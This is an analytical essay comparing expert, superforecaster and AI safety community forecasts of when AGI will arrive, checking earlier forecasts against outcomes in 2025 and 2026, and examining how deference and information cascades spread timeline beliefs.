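This calculation is approximate, and not only because of the straight line. It combines the median answers to two questions, and the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Suppose a panel has three members:

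| Chance of AGI before 2100 | Median date if it comes | Overall median date |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2035 | 2035 |
| 80% | 2050 | About 2057 |
| 50% | 2080 | 2100 |

The middle date in the last column is about 2057. The dates in the second column could instead be arranged so that the 100% forecaster says 2050, the 80% forecaster says 2080 and the 50% forecaster says 2035. The median answer to each question would still be 80% and 2050, but the overall medians would be 2050, some year after 2080, and 2100, which makes the middle date more than twenty years later. The first arrangement seems more realistic, because people who doubt that AGI will come this century presumably also expect it late if it does come. That makes 2057 a reasonable estimate, but it could be off by several years.

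The panel's other answers look less conservative than its forecast of 2057. The institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised for comparing technologies. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that it would rank with agriculture and an 11% chance that it would rank one level higher, with the rise of humans. Together, these give a 35% chance of a transformation at least as big as farming within fourteen years, whereas the panel's median answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 25%).

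Part of this difference is statistical, since the 35% comes from averages, which a few very high probabilities can pull well above the median. Some panellists may also think that AI could transform the world without passing the institute's tests for AGI.

The superforecasters sometimes expected faster progress than the experts did. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

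### Forecasting what the panel will say

LEAP's members forecast whether more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, not whether AGI would actually exist. The institute uses this format because some questions have no objective answer to check forecasts against, and a panel vote lets it score and reward the forecasts.

The question format caused trouble when the panel's first results came out in 2025. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match for reality. It then reported the answers as probabilities, writing, for example, that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

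In November 2025, a forum post called *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. It gave the example of a pollster asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. The volcanologists will all know, so the true figure will be close to either 0% or 100%. Someone who thinks there is a 51% chance of an eruption by 2050 should therefore answer 100%, and someone who thinks there is a 49% chance should answer 0%, even though neither answer is their actual probability.

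An author of the institute's report defended the format, which draws on earlier research into scoring forecasts by what other people will say. The volcano example partly supports this defence. If you report the *average* of the possible outcomes instead of the likelier one, you get 0.51 × 100% + 0.49 × 0% = 51%, which is your probability. But this works only if forecasters understand that they should report averages and if the panel will be nearly unanimous. Neither is safe to assume for a question as vague as which of three stories best fits the world.

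The blogger titotal took up the objection and explained it at length in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. By 2 December the institute had reworded the result in its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. Both now say the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

The forum post's author also complained that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, and that offering it as the minimum would push people towards expecting fast progress. The institute didn't accept this complaint, and the report's author replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

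The 2026 question about AGI avoids the problem with vote shares because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree. The 80% is therefore a real probability, but it concerns the panel's opinion, and well-informed people can disagree widely about what AI can already do, as the argument over the slow scenario shows. If AGI arrived in 2045 and sceptical panellists took five years to accept it, the right answer to the institute's question would be 2050. The format probably makes the dates somewhat later than a direct question would, although nobody seems to have measured by how much.

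LEAP's next wave, which the institute reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, turned to catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic backsliding.

### How large is the gap?

| Group | What they gave a date for | When they answered | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety leaders | AI can fully automate over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy | February 2026 | 2033 | 7 |
| Machine learning researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply (HLMI) | October 2023 | 2047 (averaged curve); 2043 (typical answer when naming a year) | 24; 20 |
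| Machine learning researchers | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply (full automation of labour) | October 2023 | 2116 (averaged curve); 2093 (typical answer when naming a year) | 93; 70 |
| LEAP experts | Most panellists agree that AI beats top professionals at nearly all desk work | April–May 2026 | 2050 if it comes before 2100; about 2057 overall | 24; 31 |
| LEAP superforecasters | The same | April–May 2026 | 2047 if it comes before 2100; about 2054 overall | 21; 28 |

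The gap between safety leaders' timelines and those of machine learning researchers could be anything from a few years to several decades. The summit's organisers asked people to name a year, so the fairest comparison is with researchers who also named a year. This comparison reduces the gap on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from 14 years to 10.

Different definitions account for some of those 10 years. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls HLMI "a very high bar" because it covers every task, including physical ones, and requires machines to be better and cheaper than people. The safety leaders' definition of AGI could be met while people still did a tenth of jobs.

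Part of the gap may be due to timing, because the machine learning researchers answered 28 months before the safety leaders did. The researchers' forecast date for HLMI had moved 13 years earlier since the previous survey. If it has since moved earlier by half that amount, the remaining gap would be three or four years, which the difference in definitions might explain.

But the summit's organisers asked about *roles*, so their question is closer to the one about occupations. The typical machine learning researcher who gave a year for that question said 2093, sixty years after the safety leaders' date. This comparison isn't fair either, because the date for all occupations depends on the one that is hardest to automate, while the safety leaders' 90% threshold can be met without it. Nobody has asked machine learning researchers about 90% of occupations. Their answer would presumably fall between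 2043 and 2093, a range too wide to be much use.

The limited evidence on machine learning researchers' opinions in 2026 suggests that they have changed. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic who works on AI, says that the field became wary of predictions after the "AI winters", when earlier overpromising had given it a bad name, and that academics are still a bit more cautious than others about speculating. But the author now finds it very hard to name concrete tasks that AI researchers would confidently call out of reach for AI anytime soon. Some researchers say that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, and then carry on with their lives as before.

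*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. The two questions are different, and wanting AI to slow down is not a forecast of when it will match people. Still, if researchers' attitudes have changed this much, their forecasts have probably changed since 2023 too.

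LEAP gives a better measure of the gap, because its members answered only two or three months after the safety leaders. Compared with the safety leaders' overall median, the LEAP experts' is about 24 years later and the superforecasters' about 21. LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, which should make its dates earlier, perhaps by the one to three years that one of the safety leaders suggested. But it also requires AGI to outperform very good professionals in *every* desk occupation, and a majority of the panel has to agree that it does. These stricter conditions could explain several years of the gap, but they seem unlikely to explain twenty.

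Most of the gap with LEAP therefore seems to come from differences in who answered. The people at the summit are more likely than most to have chosen their jobs because they expect powerful AI soon. The institute chose its experts from a much wider range of professions, some of which have little to do with forecasting AI. The groups overlap a little. For example, Todd, who has argued since early 2025 that there is a significant chance of AGI by 2030, joined LEAP that August.

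The gap may also have changed since May. In November, Lifland and colleagues brought their forecasts forward again, and all of them now think that AI that can replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027. The gap has grown if other safety researchers have reacted to the year's news in the same way and LEAP's members haven't, but it has shrunk if LEAP's members have reacted more strongly because they had further to move.

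### Within ten years or within twenty?

Outsiders don't share the expectation that human-level AI will arrive in the next decade. In the 2023 survey, the median machine learning researcher gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. About 15% of respondents put the chance at 50% or more, compared with 73% of the safety leaders for their own version of AGI. LEAP's median answers imply that the chance of AGI by 2036 is somewhat below 20%.

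Outsiders are divided on whether AGI is likely within twenty years. The median machine learning researcher who named a year for HLMI said exactly twenty years, so at least half of that group had short timelines by the twenty-year standard. Most of those who gave probabilities did not have short timelines, but their median probability of HLMI within twenty years was 30%, and about one in seven put it at 75% or more. Interpolating between LEAP's published dates gives about a one-in-three chance of AGI by 2046.

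The exception is the full automation of labour. Among respondents who gave a probability for it, the median estimate was a 2% chance within twenty years and 10% within fifty.

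## Whose forecasts have been closer to events

Safety researchers may agree on early dates because the evidence points that way. Their AGI forecasts can't yet settle this, since most of the dates are still years off. But people with short and long timelines have also forecast benchmark scores, company revenues and mathematical results, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. People with short timelines have mostly been closer on AI capabilities than superforecasters and machine learning researchers, who expected too little progress. It is less clear how much this supports short timelines for the automation of nearly all work.

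### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress over the following year, and 421 did. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Epoch AI considers these views fairly common in the AI safety community, though the dates are even earlier than those of the safety leaders who answered the February 2026 survey.

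About half of the questions concerned benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for measuring what AI can do.

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Level when they answered | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
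| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: very hard maths problems | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

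The median forecasts were good on most of the benchmarks, although the near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath involved some luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and around 10% too high among those who answered after it, so the two errors partly cancelled out.

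Forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey's starting figure was a few months old, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple within the year, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. Some respondents also gave 80% confidence ranges. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer on the benchmarks, which is about right, but only 58% did on revenue.

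People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but neither group was clearly more accurate. On the benchmark questions, the earlier group's mean accuracy score was −0.014 and the later group's was +0.059. Higher is better, and individual accuracy scores on the whole survey ranged from about −6 to 2. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39).

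Very few of the survey's respondents had long timelines, so this result doesn't vindicate that view. Half of the respondents expected HLMI after 2030 but only a tenth expected it after 2040, so about four-fifths of the later group still had short timelines by the twenty-year standard. Among people who expected HLMI fairly soon, the exact date they expected seems to have made little difference to how well they forecast the next year.

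AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says we are "naively" on track for HLMI in 2030, because the forecasters were about right on benchmarks and their median date for HLMI was 2030. The word "naively" is needed because people who predicted later dates did just as well, and the same reasoning would put us on track for their dates too.

Several prominent people with short timelines did well individually. Ajeya Cotra came third. Of the AI Futures Project staff who agreed to share their names, Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo came 8th among the 138 people who answered before the o3 announcement.

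### The 2022 tournament

The AI Digest survey can't show whether people with short timelines forecast better than superforecasters do. A better comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts between June and October 2022. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and 38 of these had known answers by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that later happened:

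| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results clearly aren't independent, since the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models lies behind all of them. If we treat them as a single piece of evidence, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 3 to 1. If they were independent, we could multiply the ratios, which would favour that view by about 65 to 1.

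Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The climate questions help explain why the experts had no overall advantage. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. On both AI and climate, the experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. It may be that experts generally expect too much from the technology they study, and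 that AI was an exception because it advanced even faster than they expected.

The superforecasters were still too cautious about AI, and safety researchers who gave that caution less weight were right to do so on these questions. But the scores cover domain experts in general, so they don't measure how accurate AI safety researchers were. Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend will continue. This was partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

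The institute also looked for a link between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk, but the correlations were all close to zero. The forecasters who had been most accurate by 2025 were about as worried about the rest of the century as the least accurate ones.

### The surprises of 2025 and 2026

Todd has compared various groups' forecasts with the progress AI made in the 18 months to October 2026. On Todd's account, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were almost the only group that was too optimistic, and only slightly.

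Todd also underestimated the pace of AI progress. As a member of LEAP, Todd forecast in 2025 that the best score on FrontierMath would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. This was one of five formal forecasts that Todd reviewed. Three outcomes fell within Todd's stated ranges, and in the other two cases progress was much faster than expected.

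Other members of the panel were further off. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* predicted that AI would score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026, the institute asked the panel to forecast METR's time horizon at 80% reliability. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

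Mathematics produced the largest error. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had expected AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize rank in about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Other forecasters had expected it sooner, but not nearly soon enough:

- In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The panel was divided: Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the top quarter of experts gave 81% and the bottom quarter 30%.
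- On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035. Their question was stricter, since the AI must work independently and a journal must publish the proof.
- Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027.

Todd failed to predict the result despite having a short timeline. Todd thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new insights. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who did predict the result, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

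Todd attributes much of the underestimation to AI progress speeding up in 2024. In early 2025 nobody could be sure the faster rate would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, a reasonable hedge that turned out too low. Machine learning researchers hadn't always underestimated progress. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 survey's predictions for 32 milestones, and at first glance the researchers seemed to have got the overall pace "just right". So people who expected rapid progress may owe some of their recent success to forecasting just before it accelerated.

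The superforecasters have since changed their minds more than the experts have. Among panellists who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their average estimate of AI's impact by 2040 by 0.39 points on the Technological Richter Scale, compared with 0.20 for experts. The superforecasters' most common choice for AI went from a technology of the decade, like credit cards, in 2025 to a technology of the century, like electricity, in 2026.

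### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The AI 2027 scenario is the most detailed short-timeline forecast that we can check against events. Its authors grade it by comparing the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. For example, if a benchmark score has risen by 15 points over a period in which the scenario predicted a rise of 20, progress is at 75% of the predicted pace.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, first estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures are included and how they are averaged. The pace varies widely between individual predictions. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Revenue has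 grown faster than predicted. Todd notes that the scenario had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Some of the scenario's political and social predictions haven't come true. In it, the Chinese government merged the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and made computing power a high priority. The AI Futures Project thinks it would have heard if that had happened. The scenario's leading company was also secure by then against criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees. The group doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI have reached this level, because they are not yet secure against today's AI agents, though they may be better protected against theft of the models themselves. The group's largest quantitative error was overestimating how much the public would worry about AI, and respondents to the AI Digest survey overestimated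 this too.

The authors chose the measures and did the grading themselves, so they were probably somewhat lenient, although they have published their calculations and admitted clear misses. A pace of 75% is also better than it sounds, because the scenario followed the authors' modal year and their medians were later. They calculate that if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario could therefore run late even if Kokotajlo's original median of 2028 was about right, or even too late.

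The AI Futures Project's forecasts have shifted more than this steady pace suggests. In December 2025, the group introduced a new model that put full coding automation three to five years later than its old one had, and by April it was moving its dates earlier again. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance, so the speed of progress surprised even the forecasters best known for expecting it to be fast. The 1.7 figure is rough, because it rests on METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress is about twice the historical rate, and METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

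Company leaders seem to have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven well-known predictions about AI, five of which it had settled by September. Only one, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. Three of the four misses came from the heads of AI companies: Amodei on AI writing 90% of code, Elon Musk on AI being smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025. Five predictions are a tiny sample, and the site covers the "loudest" ones, which are probably bolder than most.

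Todd judges company leaders more kindly than AI Forecast Ledger does, partly because the two score predictions differently. AI Forecast Ledger marks a prediction as wrong if it misses its deadline, whereas Todd measures how late the predicted event was. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders said would happen in six months took six to eighteen months. For someone deciding whether to prepare, a forecast that is a year too early is far more useful than one that is 28 years too late, like the researchers' date for the maths problem.

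But eighteen months is three times as long as six, and nobody knows whether the errors in longer forecasts grow in the same proportion. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. If errors do grow in proportion, Todd's rule would stretch that to between five and fifteen years, which gives a date between 2030 and 2040. The leaders could then be right that AGI is coming soon but wrong about the date by up to a decade.

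### From benchmarks to automation

How much a fast year for benchmarks should change someone's timeline depends on why the timeline was long in the first place. Suppose you think that short and long timelines are equally likely to be right, and that if short timelines are right, the chance of a year as fast as 2025 was 90%. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the year = odds before it × P(fast year | short) / P(fast year | long).

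How much a year of fast benchmark gains supports short timelines depends on what people with long timelines expected. Assume that people with short timelines gave such a year a 90% chance. If people with long timelines expected AI to stall, they might have given it 10%. The first estimate is 9 times the second, so a 50% probability of short timelines should rise to 90%. But if they expected benchmark scores to rise quickly and doubted that this would lead to automation, they might have given it 60%. The ratio is then only 1.5, and the probability should rise from 50% to 60%.

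Some people with long timelines do hold the second view. Epoch AI notes that Lifland and Erdil, who has argued that HLMI is several decades away, differ crucially in how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards it. Both could forecast next year's scores perfectly and still disagree about when HLMI will arrive. There are good reasons to doubt benchmarks. RE-Bench, for example, is meant to track the automation of AI research, but its tasks are tidy and provide clear feedback. Real AI research involves many tasks at once and millions of lines of code, so an AI can beat human experts on RE-Bench without being able to replace them.

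Epoch AI quotes Patel's remark that models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, found a similar pattern in an earlier Metaculus tournament, where forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated progress on other measures, including computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

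Revenue is the best evidence against Patel's remark, since customers presumably pay for AI because they find it useful. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. But that is only about a thousandth of the world's economic output, so AI could still be doing a very small share of all work.

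Broader economic data show little change so far. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. While 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 American occupations up to 2025 and found no detectable effect on employment in those where people used AI most. However, real wage growth in those occupations had fallen by 6.7%, with the losses concentrated among low earners.

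Todd points out that most forecasters, including Todd, had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Both sides made that prediction, so the lack of large effects doesn't favor long timelines over short ones. The data are also a little old, since the executives answered by early 2026 and the wage figures stop in 2025, before much of the recent growth in the use of AI agents. The data do show that success on benchmarks has not yet turned into widespread automation, the step on which Erdil and Lifland disagree.

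For many other people, the disagreement seems to be about capabilities. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults. Among the staff, 91% expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff think AI will be able to do at least four-fifths of their current job by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Yet in both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own job also expect more unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. Fast benchmark progress is stronger evidence against people who are sceptical about capabilities than against Erdil.

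Economic forecasts for 2030 should separate the two sides better. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models how different rates of AI progress would affect the American economy. The modest scenario has unemployment only 0.1 percentage points higher in 2030 because of AI, and yearly growth up by less than half a point. In the extreme one, AI has taken over almost half of the cognitive work people do today, output is growing by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers has no job. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 but slow adoption could still predict an outcome close to the modest scenario, so comparing these forecasts with events wouldn't settle every argument about when AGI will arrive.

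The 2022 tournament also included a more direct question, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

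## How timeline beliefs spread among safety researchers

People with short timelines have forecast AI capabilities fairly well, but many who hold such timelines have never made a forecast and may have taken their dates from someone who did. If so, a large group that agrees on 2033 could be repeating the judgment of two or three people. The only direct attempt to find out how common this is took place four years ago.

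### Whom people defer to

In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, Sam Clarke and a colleague asked users of the EA Forum and LessWrong whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. Among the 91 people who responded, the most common answers were their own view and Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report for Open Philanthropy had estimated when AI would become transformative by making comparisons with the computing power of brains. Each was given at least twice as often as any answer besides these two. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky (who co-founded MIRI) and Holden Karnofsky (then a head of Open Philanthropy) came next, well ahead of Metaculus and the surveys of machine learning researchers.

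Even this short list overstates the number of separate sources. Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views depended on similar assumptions and arguments.

The respondents were self-selected forum users, many of whom may not have worked on AI safety. The survey also didn't cover whom the named people deferred to. When Cotra shortened her timeline, before ChatGPT's release, she attributed most of the change to further thought and conversations with other people rather than to events. Someone who deferred to Cotra was therefore also deferring indirectly to the people she had talked to.

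The survey category "my own view" is also doubtful. One respondent later admitted that they had perhaps been too eager to claim an independent view. Their answer reflected confusion, disagreement with other people's methods, and intuitions that came at least as much from spending time around a group as from weighing evidence. Another forum user thought respondents might have wanted to look independent, even in an anonymous survey.

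Nobody seems to have repeated the exercise. The names would probably be different now, with more people citing the AI Futures Project or METR, but it is unclear whether people defer more or less than in 2022.

### What copying does to a set of forecasts

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that everyone was treating everyone else's dates as independent judgments when all the community's knowledge of timelines came from about ten people. This would make people overconfident, because they would think they had more evidence than they did. It would also lead groups whose members mostly talk to one another to converge on similar dates for no good reason. Clarke proposed that people say where their number came from. Instead of "median 2040", you might say that you defer to Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most, or that you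 have no view and don't know whom to trust.

In this example, the first speaker's date distorts the dates the others report. The middle column lists five people's private estimates. The first speaker reports 2030, and each of the others reports the average of 2030 and their own estimate.

| Speaker | Private date | Reported date |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2030 | 2030 |
| Second | 2040 | 2035 |
| Third | 2050 | 2040 |
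| Fourth | 2060 | 2045 |
| Fifth | 2070 | 2050 |
| **Mean** | **2050** | **2040** |
| **Range** | **40 years** | **20 years** |

The group's mean reported date is now ten years earlier and the range of dates is half as wide, although nobody has learned anything about AI. In general, if everyone gives the first speaker's date a weight of *w*, the range of reported dates shrinks to (1 − *w*) times its original size, and the mean moves a fraction *w* of the way to the first speaker's date. This effect doesn't favour early dates. If the person who held 2070 had spoken first, the mean would have moved to 2060.

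Clarke's remedy works in this example. If the fourth speaker says "2045, but half of that is the first speaker", a listener can double 2045 and subtract the first speaker's 2030 to get the fourth speaker's own date, 2060. In a full information cascade, the later speakers would drop their own dates and say 2030, and nobody could recover their private dates from the reports.

Copying can also inflate confidence in a single claim. Under a simple rule mentioned in one of the replies to Clarke, someone with no evidence of their own on a question multiplies their prior odds by the odds another person gives. Suppose you start at even odds that AGI will arrive by 2040 and meet three researchers who each give 3 to 1. If they reached their views independently, your odds should rise to 27 to 1, or about 96%. If two of them got their odds from the third, your odds should rise only to 3 to 1, or 75%.

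It can be hard to notice that you are deferring. Another reply argued that when someone says AI is some number of years away for various technical reasons, you may believe you are updating on the reasons when you are updating on the person. The reasons may also be one-sided, since a person who expects AGI soon may not volunteer the counterarguments. Clarke answered that being persuaded by an argument isn't deference. That is right as a definition, but it doesn't help you tell whether you were persuaded or deferred.

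A third commenter recalled asking more than a dozen people in 2018 why they thought AI was about to reach a certain threshold. They said that smart people they trusted had told them. The commenter traced the claim back through a couple of them and found that it had come, through others, from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis was right, and AI reached the threshold about a year later. So more than a dozen people held a true belief on what amounted to one person's word. When people copy a belief from each other, the number who hold it is poor evidence for it, even if it turns out to be true.

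Timeline beliefs can also spread through the reverse of copying, which one commenter called "anti-deference". If a critic such as Gary Marcus argues that today's methods can't produce AGI, and nobody in AI safety takes him seriously, people may respond by expecting AGI even sooner. They might also ignore whole disciplines relevant to timelines, such as cognitive science or the history of technology.

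### Pressure towards later dates

In a forum discussion held when Cotra's median was still 2055, Kokotajlo called information cascades one of the main reasons people's timelines were as *long* as they were, at least in the AI safety community. The usual complaint is that such copying makes timelines too short.

Kokotajlo offered two pieces of evidence and called both weak. He had polled readers for the dates they would give on their own judgment alone and the dates they gave after taking other people's opinions into account, and the dates based on their own judgment were notably earlier. He also thought that people who expected AGI in under fifteen years often kept quiet or were evasive about their reasons because they thought the information was dangerous. He added that the public found short timelines crazier than long ones.

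The poll shows that deference made those readers' timelines longer, but not that this was a mistake. Moving towards later dates was sensible if the people they deferred to had reached those dates independently, and it was a cascade only if those people were themselves copying others. The user Kokotajlo was arguing with had raised cascades first, as a worry about Kokotajlo himself. Kokotajlo had said that the people with reasonable views had medians between about 2 and 40 years away, and the other user objected to presenting this as a consensus without any public evidence.

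Some people understated how soon they expected powerful AI. A researcher who took part in an August 2020 survey described two conversations with people who might be put off by high probabilities, in which the researcher had unintentionally given uncharacteristically low chances of transformative AI within ten years. The researcher gave their real numbers in the survey, but felt uneasy about putting 65% on claims to which they expected respected colleagues to give 10%. Another forum user pointed out that if such understatement were common, anonymous surveys should produce higher numbers than public statements do, and the available surveys didn't. Those surveys measured estimates of risk, however, so they are only indirect evidence about timelines.

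Funders can affect which dates people state openly. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, argued that before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy used its money and reputation to support long timelines. He wrote that its staff said in person that funding decisions would be based on the view in Cotra's report, whose median estimate was thirty years away. He asked insiders to correct him if this was wrong, and several did. The philosopher William MacAskill had the impression that people around the funder generally had shorter timelines than the report. Replying to the LessWrong copy of the post, someone familiar with the staff's thinking wrote that most of the funder's AI safety money had probably gone to work aimed at earlier or more dangerous scenarios.

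Both sides could be right, because what an organisation publishes can differ from what its people believe. According to another reply, the hosts of a private talk in 2018, who were close to Open Philanthropy, wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that if word got out, others would conclude that AI was important to get into rather than dangerous. In that case, an outsider who copied the public date would have had longer timelines than the insiders.

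Yudkowsky also suspected that Open Philanthropy's attitudes had influenced superforecasters' predictions. The numbers don't fit this very well. In 2020, Cotra's report predicted that a single training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. In 2022, superforecasters predicted that the most expensive run would cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million even in 2050. If they had been copying Open Philanthropy, they would have predicted much higher costs. Yudkowsky answered that the funder might have rewarded disagreement only when it favoured later dates, and cited an essay contest whose prizes, he said, all went to critics arguing for longer timelines and lower risk.

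Funders may now be encouraging belief in short timelines. One researcher reports that they approached more than five funders about enhancing human intelligence, and that all of them replied that it didn't matter because timelines were short.

### The scare of 2017

The community has moved towards later dates before. Around 2020, Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, recalled a strong feeling in the community a few years earlier that short timelines were more likely than not. People had seriously debated whether to encourage anyone to start a PhD in machine learning, since AGI might arrive before they finished. By the time Garfinkel wrote, confidence in very short timelines had fallen.

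Garfinkel doubted that evidence could explain the whole change. Little new evidence for long timelines had appeared, except that AGI hadn't arrived, and people could have published many of the arguments for gradual progress a decade earlier. He concluded that something had gone wrong in how people formed either their earlier views or their later ones, and that they had deferred too much, though he warned that his memory might be exaggerated.

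A colleague, however, remembered hardly anyone changing their mind. In their experience, the average had moved because newcomers held different views. But they did remember people getting worked up after hearing that "people at OpenAI had short timelines", without knowing who these people were or how short their timelines were. A third participant had heard the worry about PhDs and wondered whether it was more common in the San Francisco Bay Area than in Europe, which would fit Clarke's picture of groups whose members converge on the same views.

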